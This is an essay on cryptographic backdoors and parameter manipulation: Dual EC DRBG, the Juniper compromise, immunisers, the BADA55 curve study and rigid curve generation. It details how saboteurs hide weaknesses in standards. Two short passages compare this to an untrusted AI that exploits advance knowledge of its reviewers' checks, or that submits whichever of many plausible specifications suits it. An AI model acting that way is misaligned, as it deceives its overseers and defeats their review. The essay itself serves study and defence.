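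On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme, costing about 250 million dollars a year, to make commercial products and standards easier for the NSA to exploit. According to the *Times*, classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers found in 2007. The article did not name Dual EC, but the description fits it. The newspapers did not publish the memos, and no outsider has produced $d$ for the standard points. The NSA's possession of the key is therefore a strong inference, although the mathematics of the backdoor is certain.

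In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, a library of cryptographic code that other companies built into their products. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator but did not deny the payment. Its chairman, Art Coviello, said in 2014 that the default had allowed RSA to meet government certification requirements. That doesn't explain why RSA chose it in 2004, two years before NIST approved the generator. RSA could also have served its government customers by offering Dual EC as an option.

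NIST advised against using Dual EC within days of the September reports. According to the project page *Dual EC DRBG*, NIST removed the algorithm from a draft revision of the standard in April 2014 and published the final revision in June 2015. By then it had also begun reviewing how it makes standards.

### Why the warnings did not stop it

Kelsey, who was editing the standard, could not judge the design and admitted this in an internal draft. He wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked for someone, perhaps "one of the NSA guys", to look the passage over. Further on, beside an argument for choosing Dual EC, he added that he was "really blowing smoke here". He had asked the right question about $Q$, but some of the experts he turned to worked for the NSA, which had supplied the design.

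Kelsey's 2013 slides end with the question "Transitive trust?", and trust in Dual EC was transitive. NIST trusted the NSA, software companies trusted NIST, and customers trusted the software companies. None of these approvals added evidence about where $Q$ came from, although each looked like a separate check.

Ferguson reported the backdoor to the ANSI committee in 2005, two years before his public talk. By Kelsey's account, it "didn't seem like a real threat". The NSA said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification. Kelsey writes that the obvious response would have been to generate new points verifiably at random and standardise those, but at least one vendor had already built a product with the old ones. The committee instead allowed users to generate their own points.

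The option for users to choose their own points was almost worthless. NIST's text advised against it because users might choose weak points, and a separate rule required the supplied points in any product that needed federal certification. That rule was already in the June 2004 draft, and nobody changed it when the option was added. A company that chose its own points would therefore have lost access to the government market. As far as Kelsey knows, nobody ever used the option.

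Supporters of Dual EC had to explain why anyone should want it, since the other three generators in the NIST standard were up to a thousand times faster. In his workshop slides, Johnson claimed "increased assurance". The standard likewise presented Dual EC as the only one of the four whose security was related to a hard problem in number theory. A proof linking a generator to a well-studied problem is worth having, but nobody had published one for Dual EC as specified. Brown proved a related result in March 2006 for a version that discards more bits, and his proof requires $Q$ to be random.

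Even a complete proof would have shown only that an outsider who can predict the output can also solve the hard problem. The holder of $d$ never has to solve it, because they chose $d$ first and used it to compute one of the published points. Reviewers who asked how hard the problem was could have correctly concluded that it was hard, and been reassured, while the backdoor stayed in place.

In its letter to Schneier, NIST wrongly put the burden of proof on outsiders. Without the key, they could not have produced evidence that someone held it, so the lack of evidence was to be expected whether or not the NSA had kept $d$. The available evidence concerned the designers' opportunity to create a backdoor. They had been free to choose $Q$, had not explained their choice, and had prevented discussion of a safer method. That was enough to justify replacing $Q$, which would have taken little effort.

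Secrecy and price also limited outside criticism. The ANSI documents were not freely available, and Kelsey says this made it hard to get feedback from academics. NIST published its own draft but allowed only six and a half weeks for comments.

When critics did speak up, they overestimated the effect of their criticism. Schneier thought Dual EC made no sense as a trap, because its weakness was public and it was too slow for anyone to use willingly. By the end of 2007 most cryptographers considered it dead. Yet in 2013 NIST's list of validated products included dozens of commercial libraries that contained it. The critics had assessed the algorithm correctly but had not considered that someone might pay a vendor to use it.

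*Vulnerability of the RNG ecosystem* (2014) describes this as an attack on the whole process from design to deployment. A saboteur can publish favourable evaluations, edit standards, watch for changes that would disable the backdoor, and pay for adoption. The paper deliberately leaves open whether the NSA did all this with Dual EC, because defenders have to protect the whole process either way.

### Tests with substituted points

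A backdoor in a random number generator is useful only if enough raw output reaches an eavesdropper. Real programs might reveal too little, or mix in data that the eavesdropper can't guess. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, tested whether the backdoor could be exploited in TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. They replaced the standard points in four TLS libraries with points whose secret they knew, then tried to recover the generator's state from the unencrypted data that a server sends when it sets up a connection.

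The researchers recovered the generator's state in all four implementations, after repairing a bug in one of them. On a small computing cluster, the attack took at most about two and a half seconds against the C version of RSA's BSAFE and about an hour against the Java version. Microsoft's SChannel took between one and three hours, depending on how many connections the attacker had observed. OpenSSL took about a second if the attacker knew the extra data that it mixed in, and at least 83 minutes otherwise, with the time doubling for each further unknown bit. Once they had the state, the researchers could decrypt the connection. In some configurations they could also recover the server's long-term signing key, which would let an attacker impersonate the server.

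None of these attacks depended on the March 2007 change. That weakens the case that the change mattered much in practice, but we can infer little from it about why someone wanted the change.

A certified version of OpenSSL had a bug that made it fail its own self-test whenever a user switched Dual EC on. Probably nobody had ever used it that way. If a certificate can cover code that cannot run, it is weak evidence on the harder question of whether the algorithm is safe.

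BSAFE also supported Extended Random, a proposed addition to TLS that an NSA employee had co-written. It makes each side send more random data unencrypted, which reduces the computation needed to use the backdoor. The stated reason was that high-security connections needed longer random values, but Bernstein and colleagues know of no attack that the extra length would prevent. The version of BSAFE that the researchers studied had the feature turned off. Green reports in *The strange story of "Extended Random"* that people later found it turned on in ordinary Canon printers, where it interfered with a new version of TLS. He takes this as evidence of a concerted effort by the NSA, but concedes that an innocent explanation is always possible.

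### The NSA's defence

Richard George, technical director of the NSA's defensive branch until 2011, defended the agency in a talk in May 2014. He said the NSA had wanted Dual EC for its own use and had expected nobody else to adopt something so ugly and slow. He had told the standard's editors that others could use any parameters they liked. He also said he had challenged critics to generate their own parameters and show that the attack worked in real life, and that nobody had done so.

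Checkoway and colleagues had posted such a demonstration the month before. The reported payment to RSA is also hard to reconcile with his account, in which nobody else was expected to use the generator. Bernstein and colleagues say they know of no public comment from the NSA on that payment, the certification rule, or the instruction to Johnson not to discuss a safer $Q$.

In a letter to the American Mathematical Society's *Notices* in early 2015, Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, called the agency's failure to drop Dual EC after the 2007 warning "regrettable" and said that the cost of replacing it in defence systems had not been a good enough reason to keep supporting it. But he defended the original decision, arguing that the standard offered three other generators and did not make Dual EC the default. He also said that the NSA's points were necessary for accreditation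 but only certain defence applications had to use them, and that the public had studied the concern in 2007.

Green replied that these statements were misleading even where they were true. RSA had made Dual EC the default, even though NIST had not. Certification tests used the NSA's points, so it was unclear how a company could certify a product with any others. Members of the closed ANSI committee knew about the danger by 2005, but RSA's customers, who were already using the generator, had no way of hearing about it. Green objected mainly to what the NSA did before 2007, whereas Wertheimer regretted its conduct after that.

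### Juniper: an outsider changes the point

In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of devices that encrypt traffic between an organisation's sites. One of the changes let an attacker decrypt that traffic. Juniper gave few details, so Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues compared dozens of versions of the software to work out what had happened, and published their findings in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018).

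Juniper had added Dual EC in 2008, with two precautions. It used its own $Q$ instead of the NSA's, and it fed the output of Dual EC into a second, conventional generator, which was supposed to produce the numbers the device used. The second precaution failed because two parts of the program shared a loop counter, so the second generator never ran and the device sent out raw Dual EC output. A laboratory had certified ScreenOS as using the second generator without noticing that it never ran. The first precaution works only if nobody knows the secret for the new $Q$, and Juniper has never explained how it generated that $Q$.

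In 2012 somebody with access to Juniper's source code replaced its $Q$ with another point and changed the expected answer in the self-test to match. Official releases contained the new point for more than three years. The output still looked random, so neither customers nor Juniper's own tests could have detected the change. Researchers confirmed that the attack was practical by buying a device, installing a point of their own and decrypting recorded connections. They could not tell who had made the 2012 change.

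Juniper first responded by putting its old $Q$ back. It agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press had covered the researchers' findings.

The NSA calls a weakness that only it can exploit "NOBUS", short for "nobody but us". Dual EC looks like an example because outsiders can't calculate $d$, but the intruder at Juniper took control of the backdoor without calculating it, by replacing one constant. This was much less conspicuous than adding a backdoor to a product that had none. A design with room for a backdoor is therefore a risk even if its author is honest and has destroyed the key.

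### Repairs that did not require proof

Several easy changes would have disabled the backdoor in Dual EC. The most direct is to generate $Q$ in public. Someone publishes a string of text, hashes it, and uses the result as the $x$ coordinate of $Q$, trying again if no point on the curve has that coordinate. Certicom's patent application described this method in 2005. If $P$ is the curve's usual starting point, as it is in the NIST standard, choosing the string doesn't make it any easier to find $d$. Trying millions of strings wouldn't help either, because finding $d$ is just as hard for each new $Q$.

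Shumow and Ferguson suggested generating a random $Q$ for every copy of the generator and discarding more of each output. Dropping 16 of the 256 bits leaves an attacker with $2^{16}$ possibilities to try, whereas dropping half, which they considered reasonable, leaves $2^{128}$, about as much work as solving the underlying discrete logarithm problem directly. Each step would then yield 128 bits instead of 240, so the generator, already slow, would take nearly twice as long to produce the same amount of output.

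Discarding more bits was also the obvious way to fix the bias that academics reported in 2006. Bernstein and colleagues point out that this would have closed the backdoor too, more than a year before Shumow and Ferguson's talk. Reviewers could have removed the backdoor without detecting it if they had insisted on fixing an ordinary, provable defect.

But the NIST standard fixed the number of output bits as well as the points, so a user who had to follow it could only process the output afterwards. Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues studied when such processing, which they call an immuniser, makes a backdoor useless (*A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators*, 2015). Researchers have since looked for similar ways to make backdoors in neural networks useless.

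Hashing the output of Dual EC, the natural defence, would hide the points that the known attack needs. However, Dodis and colleagues proved that no fixed immuniser (a function applied to the output to defeat a backdoor) works against every saboteur. A saboteur who knows the function in advance can design a different generator that still leaks its state through it. Truncating the output fails for the same reason.

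What does work is a salted hash, in which users hash each output together with a random string, the salt, chosen independently of the generator's design. The saboteur may learn the salt later, when trying to exploit the backdoor, but the generator itself must not depend on it. Suppose the generator produces $q$ outputs of $n$ bits and the salt has $k$ bits. Let $\delta$ be the advantage with which an outsider without the secret can tell the raw output from random bits. Dodis and colleagues prove that the saboteur's advantage in telling the treated output from random bits is at most

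$$\delta + \frac{q^2}{2^n} + \frac{q_G}{2^k} + q\,q_A\sqrt{\delta + \frac{1}{2^n}},$$

where $q_G$ and $q_A$ are the numbers of times that the generator and the saboteur compute the hash. The first two terms bound the chance that the generator repeats an output, and the third the chance that it guesses the salt. The last term covers the saboteur guessing a raw output. This is unlikely even for someone who knows the secret, because a generator with guessable outputs would repeat itself across fresh starting states, and outsiders would notice.

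The proof assumes that the starting state is random and outside the saboteur's control, that the hash behaves like an ideal random function, and that $\delta$ is tiny. No real hash behaves exactly like an ideal random function, although the paper also gives a proof under a different strong assumption. Dual EC's known bias makes $\delta$ about 0.001, so the last term exceeds 1 once $q\,q_A$ reaches a few dozen, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. A salted hash would probably still protect Dual EC, but the proof covers only generators that are sound apart from the backdoor.

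Later work found further limits. Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues (2016), in *Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators*, showed that saboteurs can build stronger backdoors than Dodis and colleagues had envisaged. Ball and colleagues showed that standard proof techniques cannot prove a salted immuniser secure from any ordinary, testable assumption about a hard problem. They also studied combining the outputs of two separately started generators, which needs no salt. Hashing the two outputs together is safe if the hash is ideal, but under a plausible assumption, XORing them is not safe in general. They conclude that practical immunisers probably exist but cryptographers are unlikely to find a clean security proof for one.

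The order of events matters in all this work. A salt helps because the saboteur has to commit to a design before anyone chooses the salt. If an untrusted AI knew which checks or modifications a team would apply to its proposal, it would have the same advantage as a saboteur who knows the hash in advance.

Users who were free to choose a generator could more easily have used one of the other three in NIST's 2006 standard, which were all built only from hash functions or symmetric ciphers. Dodis and colleagues proved that a generator with a backdoor like Dual EC's, whose output looks random to everyone but the backdoor's holder, is equivalent to a form of public-key encryption. Nobody knows how to build practical public-key encryption from hash functions and symmetric ciphers alone, which may explain why nobody has reported such a backdoor in a generator made only of those parts.

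## Elliptic curve parameters: transparent generation and rigidity

The NSA also supplied the coefficients of the elliptic curves that NIST standardised in 2000, which protect far more traffic than Dual EC did. After the press reports of September 2013, Bruce Schneier wrote that he no longer trusted the constants in elliptic-curve systems. If the NSA did sabotage the curves, as he suspected, it might have known of a weakness that affects a small share of curves and searched until it found a curve that had it. Dual EC was different because it had an extra point $Q$ that could conceal a secret number, and nobody has found a way to hide such a number in an ordinary curve.

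### Why users share a curve

Two people can agree on a key over an open line if each picks a secret number, $a$ or $b$, and they send each other the points $aP$ and $bP$. Each multiplies the point they receive by their own number, and both get $abP$. This works only if they use the same prime, coefficients and starting point $P$, so a standard has to specify them.

Groups of users could generate their own curves, but most curves are unsuitable. The best general attack gets easier if the number of points on the curve has only small prime factors, so designers want that number to be prime or nearly so. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, counted the points on a million curves that used the prime from NIST's P-224. About one in 270 had a prime number of points. Many designers also want the curve's twist to meet this requirement, because carelessly written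 software can end up computing on this companion curve by mistake. Only about one curve in 31,000 passed both tests.

In the 1990s this search was slow. Bernstein and Lange (2024), in *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography*, cite a 1998 program that needed just under a minute per curve. The search is easy today, but people still share curves. Sharing helps attackers a little, because breaking a million keys on one curve takes only about a thousand times as much computation as breaking one key. Bernstein and Lange point out that moving everyone to a larger shared curve is a more efficient remedy than giving each user a different curve.

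Besides compatibility and official rules, people may choose a standard curve because they believe the committee chose it for its security, a reason Bernstein and Lange (2013) listed in an earlier talk, *Security dangers of the NIST curves*. This is the belief that a hostile author could exploit.

### The chance of a weak curve

Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of all the curves that pass the public tests have a weakness that only the author knows about. If the author has no choice, the standard curve is weak with probability $\varepsilon$. If the author can choose among $N$ acceptable curves, all of them are sound with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, assuming that the curves are independent of each other. The author therefore finds a weak one with probability

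$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N \approx N\varepsilon,$$

where the approximation holds as long as $N\varepsilon$ is small. Bernstein and Lange (2016), in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*, give this formula. If one curve in a million is weak, an author with a thousand candidates succeeds about one time in a thousand. With a million candidates the chance is 63%, and with a billion it is practically certain.

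Outsiders cannot know $\varepsilon$ for a secret weakness, but published weaknesses give some idea of the range. Bernstein and colleagues estimated the success rates of known attacks against curves not designed to resist them at about one in 16 to one in 30 million. Some weaknesses are much rarer. If a curve has exactly $p$ points, where $p$ is its prime, the secret multiplier is very easy to recover, but fewer than one curve in $2^{100}$ has this property at the size of P-224. Three groups published that attack in 1998 and 1999, shortly after the NSA had chosen its seeds, so it was reasonable to wonder what else the agency might know.

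Some standard curves were published without any explanation of where their coefficients came from, including one from the Chinese government in 2010 and one from the French security agency ANSSI in 2011. A designer who gives no explanation can choose a weak curve and publish it directly. The designer could exploit even a weakness that affects only a handful of curves, provided those curves passed the public tests.

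### Hashed seeds

NIST's curves came with a defence against this. Their author picks a string of bits called a seed and hashes it with SHA-1 to get a number $c$. The curve is $y^2 = x^3 - 3x + b$, where $b$ must satisfy $b^2c = -27$ modulo $p$. If no such $b$ exists, or if the curve fails the public tests, the author tries another seed. Since the standard includes the seed, anyone can repeat the calculation.

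An author who knows of only a few weak curves cannot use them here, because nobody knows how to work backwards from a curve to a seed. But if weak curves are common enough, the author can try seeds until one produces a weak curve, then publish only that seed. The method proves only that $b$ came from a hash, although the ANSI standard that introduced it claimed that it "serves as proof" that the parameters were random. The cryptographer Michael Scott pointed out the problem in 1999, soon after NIST announced the curves. If one curve in a million had a weakness known to the NSA, he wrote, the agency could try a million seeds to find one that suited it. He asked, "Do they want to be distrusted?" and recommended using the digits of pi instead.

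Bernstein and colleagues showed how little computing this takes. Their paper, a mock manual for a saboteur called Jerry, is known as BADA55, after a string of hexadecimal (base-16) digits they planted in their curves as a harmless stand-in for a secret weakness. They searched for seeds that gave a coefficient beginning with BADA55EC, which happens once in $2^{32}$ tries. They also required both the curve and its twist to have a prime number of points, which happens about once in $2^{15}$ tries.

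They therefore expected to hash about $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) seeds. A cluster of 41 graphics cards, each computing 170 million hashes a second, found a 256-bit curve within seven hours. They had replaced NIST's procedure with a simpler one that uses a newer hash function. The change is easy to defend as an improvement, and it also made the search faster. Checking for a real weakness would probably take longer than checking for a string of digits, so seven hours is likely an underestimate. The NSA of the late 1990s had slower machines, but it would have needed far fewer tries to find a curve with a weakness as common as the one Scott imagined.

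### Jerry Solinas's forgotten sentence

The seeds came from Jerry Solinas, a mathematician at the NSA. The day after the first version of the BADA55 paper appeared in July 2014, he emailed Bernstein to say he had enjoyed it. Bernstein asked him where the seeds had come from. Solinas replied that his team had hashed a humorous message, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", probably with a counter attached. His colleague Bob Reiter had written the code. Neither man could remember the exact words, and they had found no archive. "We really didn't think it would ever matter", Solinas wrote. Bernstein and Lange published the exchange in 2024.

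This account contradicts an industry standard from 2000 that included the same curves and said their author had repeatedly selected random seeds. The contradiction doesn't make Solinas's version sinister, because the standard's writers may simply have assumed that the seeds were random.

Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered $12,288 for the sentences behind five of the seeds, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity. Half would go to the first person to find any one of the sentences. He expected the counter to be small, because roughly one hash in a few hundred gives a usable curve. For P-256, the counter has a 99% chance of being below 1,175. Solinas had already tried every similar phrase he could think of, and Bernstein and Lange had spent some computing time on the problem before giving up.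 A copy of Valsorda's page saved in July 2026 listed no winner.

Solinas thought that recovering the sentence would prove the NSA's innocence. Bernstein and Lange answer that it would be no evidence at all, because a saboteur can search through sentences as easily as through random strings. An office of 20 people with different names gives 1,330 ways to mention two or three of them in alphabetical order. Allowing also for variations in titles, punctuation, the format of the counter and the size of the raise, Bernstein and Lange count far more than a billion plausible messages.

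Their conclusion is a little too strong, since it depends on which sentence turns up. If it were one of the first thousand people would think of, with the lowest counter that works, a saboteur would have had few candidates to choose from, and would have been very unlikely to find a curve with a weakness that affects only one in a billion. But people have already tried the obvious sentences, so any that remains to be found is probably more elaborate and would reassure us less.

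### Whether a weak class could have stayed hidden

Neal Koblitz, one of the two inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes have argued that the suspicion is implausible whatever the seeds were. An agency that can search only a limited number of seeds is likely to find a weak curve only if the weakness is fairly common. For a 256-bit curve, they considered a class of about $2^{209}$ weak curves, or roughly one curve in $10^{14}$. They think it highly unlikely that academic researchers would have missed such a large class since 1997. Valsorda finds this convincing.

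Bernstein and Lange reply that researchers find weak curves by studying possible lines of attack, not by sampling curves, so the size of a class is a poor guide to how soon anyone will notice it. They add that most people with the right knowledge have been busy with other topics. The two also published an algorithm that could steer the choice of seed towards a much smaller class, of very roughly $2^{64}$ curves. Koblitz and Menezes estimated that the algorithm would need at least $2^{86}$ elementary operations, which they said was almost certainly beyond the NSA in 1997. Bernstein and Lange calculated that half a million ordinary processors of the time could have done that many operations in a year, for about a tenth of the agency's annual budget.

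That calculation shows that the NSA could have carried out the search, but gives no reason to think that it knew of a class of weak curves to search for. The long absence of a published attack is better evidence, and it suggests that the curves are safe but does not prove it. Bernstein (2025), in *Is elliptic-curve cryptography safe?*, gives the example of RC4, a popular, standardised cipher that was the subject of many papers and still turned out to be breakable.

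Valsorda also argues that the NSA would be unlikely to plant a weak curve, because anyone who discovered the weakness could exploit it and the agency is supposed to prefer "nobody but us" backdoors like the one in Dual EC. Bernstein and Lange say they have seen no evidence that the NSA limits itself to such backdoors. If the NSA's own account is right, the history of DES supports them, because a shorter key helps anyone with enough computers.

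Nobody has shown that the NIST curves contain a backdoor. Bernstein and colleagues state that they are not claiming anyone has carried out the attack they describe. One public commenter on NIST's signature standard knew of no significant attack specific to the NIST curves (NIST, 2015).

### Digits of pi and e

A nothing-up-my-sleeve number is a constant taken from a familiar source to show that its author didn't choose it for a hidden purpose. The name comes from magicians, who show the audience their empty sleeves. Cryptographers have used such numbers for decades. The hash function MD5 uses the sines of the whole numbers from 1 to 64, SHA-1 uses square roots, and the cipher RC5 uses the golden ratio.

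In 2005 Brainpool, a German consortium, applied the idea to curves. It called NIST's unexplained seeds a "major issue" and derived its own from the digits of pi for the primes and $e$ for the coefficients. A program hashes the first seed, tests the resulting curve, and increments the seed until a curve passes. Brainpool published the procedure so that anyone could check that its curves were the first to pass.

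Ten years later the BADA55 Research Team (2015) ran the procedure in the Brainpool standard and reproduced only the 512-bit curve. The standard's smaller curves had come from a different procedure, and apparently nobody had checked. When the second coefficient was unsuitable, the published procedure chose a new first coefficient, whereas the procedure actually used kept the first coefficient and tried again for the second. The first two drafts of Brainpool's later internet specification lacked the correct procedure, which was added only after a reader, Hal Finney, asked for a procedure.

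Anyone could have seen another flaw by looking at the numbers. In the 256-bit curve, the last 24 hexadecimal digits of one coefficient are the same as the first 24 of the other. The program used the same counting step to move from one coefficient to the next and to extend a hash that was too short, so it hashed the same input twice. Bernstein and Lange noticed this in 2013, eight years after publication, and a Brainpool author called it "unfortunate".

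Neither mistake is known to make the curves easier to attack, and an honest slip explains both. But a published procedure protects users only if somebody reruns it, and for years people trusted these curves partly because anyone could check them.

### A million plausible procedures

A more basic problem is that there are many familiar constants, and many ways to turn each into a curve. Bernstein and colleagues demonstrated this with a 224-bit curve that looks more carefully designed than Brainpool's, but has a coefficient containing the string BADA55. The curve starts from the cosine of 1, uses a state-of-the-art hash function, and avoids the repeated digits by making the two seeds as different as possible.

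They had decided on the string in advance and then looked for a respectable procedure that would produce it. These are the options they combined:

| Choice | Options tried |
|---|---|
| Constant: pi, $e$, $\sqrt{2}$, the cosine of 1 and others, or their reciprocals | about 34 |
| Which digits to start from, and whether to round | about 3 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of the counter | 9 |
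| Length of the input to the hash | 6 |
| Order of the bytes | 2 |
| How to derive one coefficient's seed from the other's | 8 |

Multiplying these gives nearly 900,000 procedures, or about $2^{20}$. Each option has a reason behind it. An author can defend a 32-bit counter by saying that computers use 32-bit numbers, or a shorter one by saying that it is just long enough.

The string has six hexadecimal digits and could appear at any of 123 places in the coefficient, so the probability that it appears is $123/2^{24}$, or about $2^{-17}$. The expected number of procedures that produce it is

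$$N\varepsilon = 2^{20} \times 2^{-17} = 8.$$

Since this is well above 1, it no longer approximates a probability. The full formula gives a 99.97% chance of at least one success. The search took a few hours on a cluster, and the string turned up in several procedures. The researchers published a second example, based on $e$, to show that they hadn't simply picked out an amusing string afterwards.

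The researchers conclude that a designer working under Brainpool's criteria could target a weakness that affects one curve in a million. If the designer could also vary the prime and the shape of the curve, they estimate that more than $2^{30}$ procedures would be available, enough to target a one-in-a-billion weakness. These figures depend on what the public would accept, which nobody has measured. The researchers extrapolated from constants that had drawn no complaints. A sceptical committee might reject some of the combinations, but it would have to reject nearly all of them to make much difference. Rejecting 90% of the roughly one million procedures possible under Brainpool's criteria would still leave about 100,000.

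Reviewers see only one candidate, so it is hard for them to estimate how many they would have accepted. The researchers report that people shown a single procedure usually notice a few of the choices in it and can't believe that the number of acceptable candidates reaches a million. An AI would benefit from the same mistake if it could draft many specifications, give sensible reasons for each, and submit the one that suited it.

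### The smallest coefficient

Other designers dropped the hash and took the smallest coefficient that passes the tests. A group at Microsoft proposed such curves in 2014 under the name NUMS, for "nothing up my sleeve". *Rigid Parameter Generation for ECC* (Black, 2014) describes a deterministic algorithm of this kind for use on the internet.

This leaves no seed to search through, but "smallest" has a meaning only after the author has fixed everything else. Bernstein and colleagues went through the arguments that designers had made in published proposals and counted the choices an author could justify. There were four security levels, eight sizes of prime, eight shapes of prime and 24 combinations of curve shape and point count, as well as several smaller choices. For example, the prime might have exactly twice as many bits as the security level, or one bit fewer, or two. The product is

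$$4 \times 8 \times 8 \times 2 \times 2 \times 24 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 294{,}912.$$

An author with that many candidates would have about a 95% chance of finding a curve with a weakness that affects one curve in 100,000. The evidence here is weaker than for Brainpool, because the researchers counted the options but did not generate the curves. They offered to generate them if someone set a suitable challenge.

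Bernstein's own Curve25519, published in 2006, meets a stricter requirement. Its equation is $y^2 = x^3 + 486662x^2 + x$ modulo $2^{255} - 19$. He chose the prime because arithmetic is fast modulo a number so close to a power of two, and the form of the equation because it allows especially fast multiplication of points. Small coefficients also save time, and 486662 is the smallest that suits the fast method and for which both the curve and its twist pass his security tests.

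A designer who promises the fastest curve has to produce working software that beats the competition, which rules out most of the curves the designer could otherwise justify. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that fewer than 80 primes are competitive. With 12 combinations of security criteria for each prime, that leaves fewer than 960 curves. Bernstein was judging his own design, but the calculation is public, and the estimate is meant to overstate the number of curves a saboteur could choose from.

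The formula makes it possible to compare the defences. The last column assumes that one acceptable curve in a million is secretly weak.

| Defence | Candidates | Chance of a weak curve |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of an unexplained seed | limited only by computing power | nearly certain |
| Hash of a familiar constant | about $2^{20}$ | 65% |
| Smallest coefficient | 294,912 | 26% |
| Fastest curve | fewer than 960 | below 0.1% |

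These are the chances that a dishonest author who knows of such a weakness will succeed. An honest author gets a weak curve one time in a million whichever method they use.

### Rigidity

Bernstein and Lange run a website called SafeCurves, which rates curves on several criteria. SafeCurves' *Rigidity* defines rigidity as a feature of a curve-generation process that limits the number of curves the process can generate. The definition has four levels:

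- *Fully rigid*: the author has explained the whole process. Curve25519 is in this class.
- *Somewhat rigid*: some parts are unexplained, but they give the author little control. The Brainpool curves are here, as is secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin uses.
- *Manipulatable*: the process has a large unexplained input, so the author can search through many curves. This is the rating of the NIST curves.
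- *Trivially manipulatable*: the author can also work backwards from a chosen curve to the input. The French curve of 2011 is an example.

The page dates from October 2013, before the BADA55 study. Bernstein and Lange have since suggested that the criterion should perhaps be strict enough to exclude Brainpool's method, because that method allows so many curves.

Even a fully rigid process leaves the designer free to choose the criteria. In choosing Curve25519, for example, Bernstein excluded two lower coefficients, 358990 and 464586, that had passed the main tests, because a user's secret key could theoretically coincide with a prime used in the system. The precaution is reasonable, and nobody has suggested a hidden motive. But a designer who thought it unnecessary would have chosen a different curve and could have called it equally rigid.

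SafeCurves acknowledges this freedom and predicts that public research will lead to agreement on the criteria. So far, agreement has been only partial. The number of points on Curve25519 is eight times a prime, which permits its fast arithmetic. According to Valsorda, practitioners have since learned the hard way that curves with a prime number of points, such as NIST's, avoid a class of attacks. He calls rigidity overrated because no choice is objectively best and one can make a rational case for many. *BADA55 elliptic curves*, a mailing-list reply to the study, defends full rigidity more modestly, as an attempt to minimise arbitrary choices, some of which will always remain. Bernstein and colleagues themselves know of no proposal that reduces the options to a single curve.

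A rigid curve can still be insecure. The SafeCurves table rates one curve as fully rigid, but anyone can break it. Its designers built it to have exactly $p$ points, using the most concise method in the literature. Rigidity makes it harder for an author to *choose* a weak curve, but it doesn't protect against a weakness that all curves share or that nobody yet knows about. If Valsorda's reading of the NSA notice is right, and both P-256 and Curve25519 are weaker than people thought, the cause is a weakness of this kind, because NIST's choice of seeds could not explain an attack on both.

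Some people worry that the tidy structure of a rigid curve is itself a danger, and that random coefficients would be safer. The structured S-box in Kuznyechik aroused suspicion partly for this reason, although the trouble there was that its designers had denied the structure. Bernstein and Lange see no basis for guessing whether structured or random curves are more exposed to an unknown attack. They mention a related family of curves in which random members are weaker than certain special ones, and say that randomness helps in other systems.

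Some parameters don't need this scrutiny. In ordinary protocols, an author gains nothing by choosing the starting point $P$ on a given curve, because a weakness at one point would be a weakness at all of them. If it were easy to recover multipliers for some point $W$, an attacker could write $P$ and $kP$ as multiples of $W$ and divide the second multiplier by the first to get $k$. Dual EC was different because its security depended on nobody knowing how its two published points were related.

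Leaving such choices to users also has risks. In 2020 Microsoft patched a Windows flaw, known as CurveBall, that came from letting digital certificates specify their own starting point. Fixed parameters would have prevented attackers from choosing a point that made a forged signature appear to come from Microsoft.

Bernstein and Lange have warned that arguing about backdoors distracts people from demonstrable problems. Most of the elliptic-curve failures in their chronology are software mistakes, such as programs whose running time reveals the key. They designed SafeCurves mainly to favour curves for which simple code is also secure. Rigidity is one of its many criteria and addresses a threat that nobody has yet observed in a standard curve.

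### Seeds from public randomness

Another way to limit the author is to take the seed from a future event that nobody controls. The author first publishes the complete procedure for turning the event's result into a curve, then waits for the event. *Safecurves v Brainpool / Rigid v Pseudorandom*, an exchange on the mailing list of a group that advises on internet cryptography, suggests hashing the prices of the S&P 500 shares on a given future date.

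If this works, $N$ falls to 1 and the chance of a weak curve falls to $\varepsilon$. The author still makes all the choices that the BADA55 researchers exploited, but must make them without knowing which curve will result. The salt that Dodis and colleagues proposed for random number generators works on the same principle.

An attacker would then target the source of randomness. Bernstein and Lange warn against using Bitcoin data without careful study, because manipulating it might be well within an attacker's budget. Even without full control, an attacker who could foresee and suppress a thousand results would again have a thousand candidates, and the formula would apply as before. An author who could abandon the exercise after an unfavorable draw and announce a new one would gain in the same way.

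Later users also have to believe that the author published the procedure first. According to the same mailing-list exchange, sceptics might still suspect that somebody had written the definition of the seed afterwards, whatever the records showed. A share price looks random to everyone on the day, but twenty years later users have to rely on archives to confirm the order of events. A rigid curve doesn't have this problem, because its justification doesn't depend on that order.

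Checking the result can also take a lot of computation. To confirm that a curve is the first to pass, a reviewer has to show that every earlier candidate fails, which may mean counting the points on thousands of curves. Flori, Plût and colleagues (2015) sketched a transparent way to generate curves that comes with a certificate, a file of intermediate results that reduces the computation needed for checking. They worked at ANSSI, the agency that had published a curve without explanation four years earlier.

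## Open competitions and hostile review, from AES to post-quantum standards

Publishing a procedure, or holding an author to strict criteria, limits what one designer can do. When NIST set out to replace DES in 1997, it instead invited anyone in the world to propose a cipher, published the entries, and relied largely on the entrants to attack each other's work.

### The AES competition

NIST published its requirements for AES in September 1997, before it had seen any designs. The cipher had to encrypt 128 bits at a time with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and its owners had to give up royalties if it won. Each team had to submit a full specification, the reasons for its design and its own analysis of known attacks. NIST said it would judge security first, then what it called "cost" (mostly speed and memory), and then qualities such as flexibility and simplicity.

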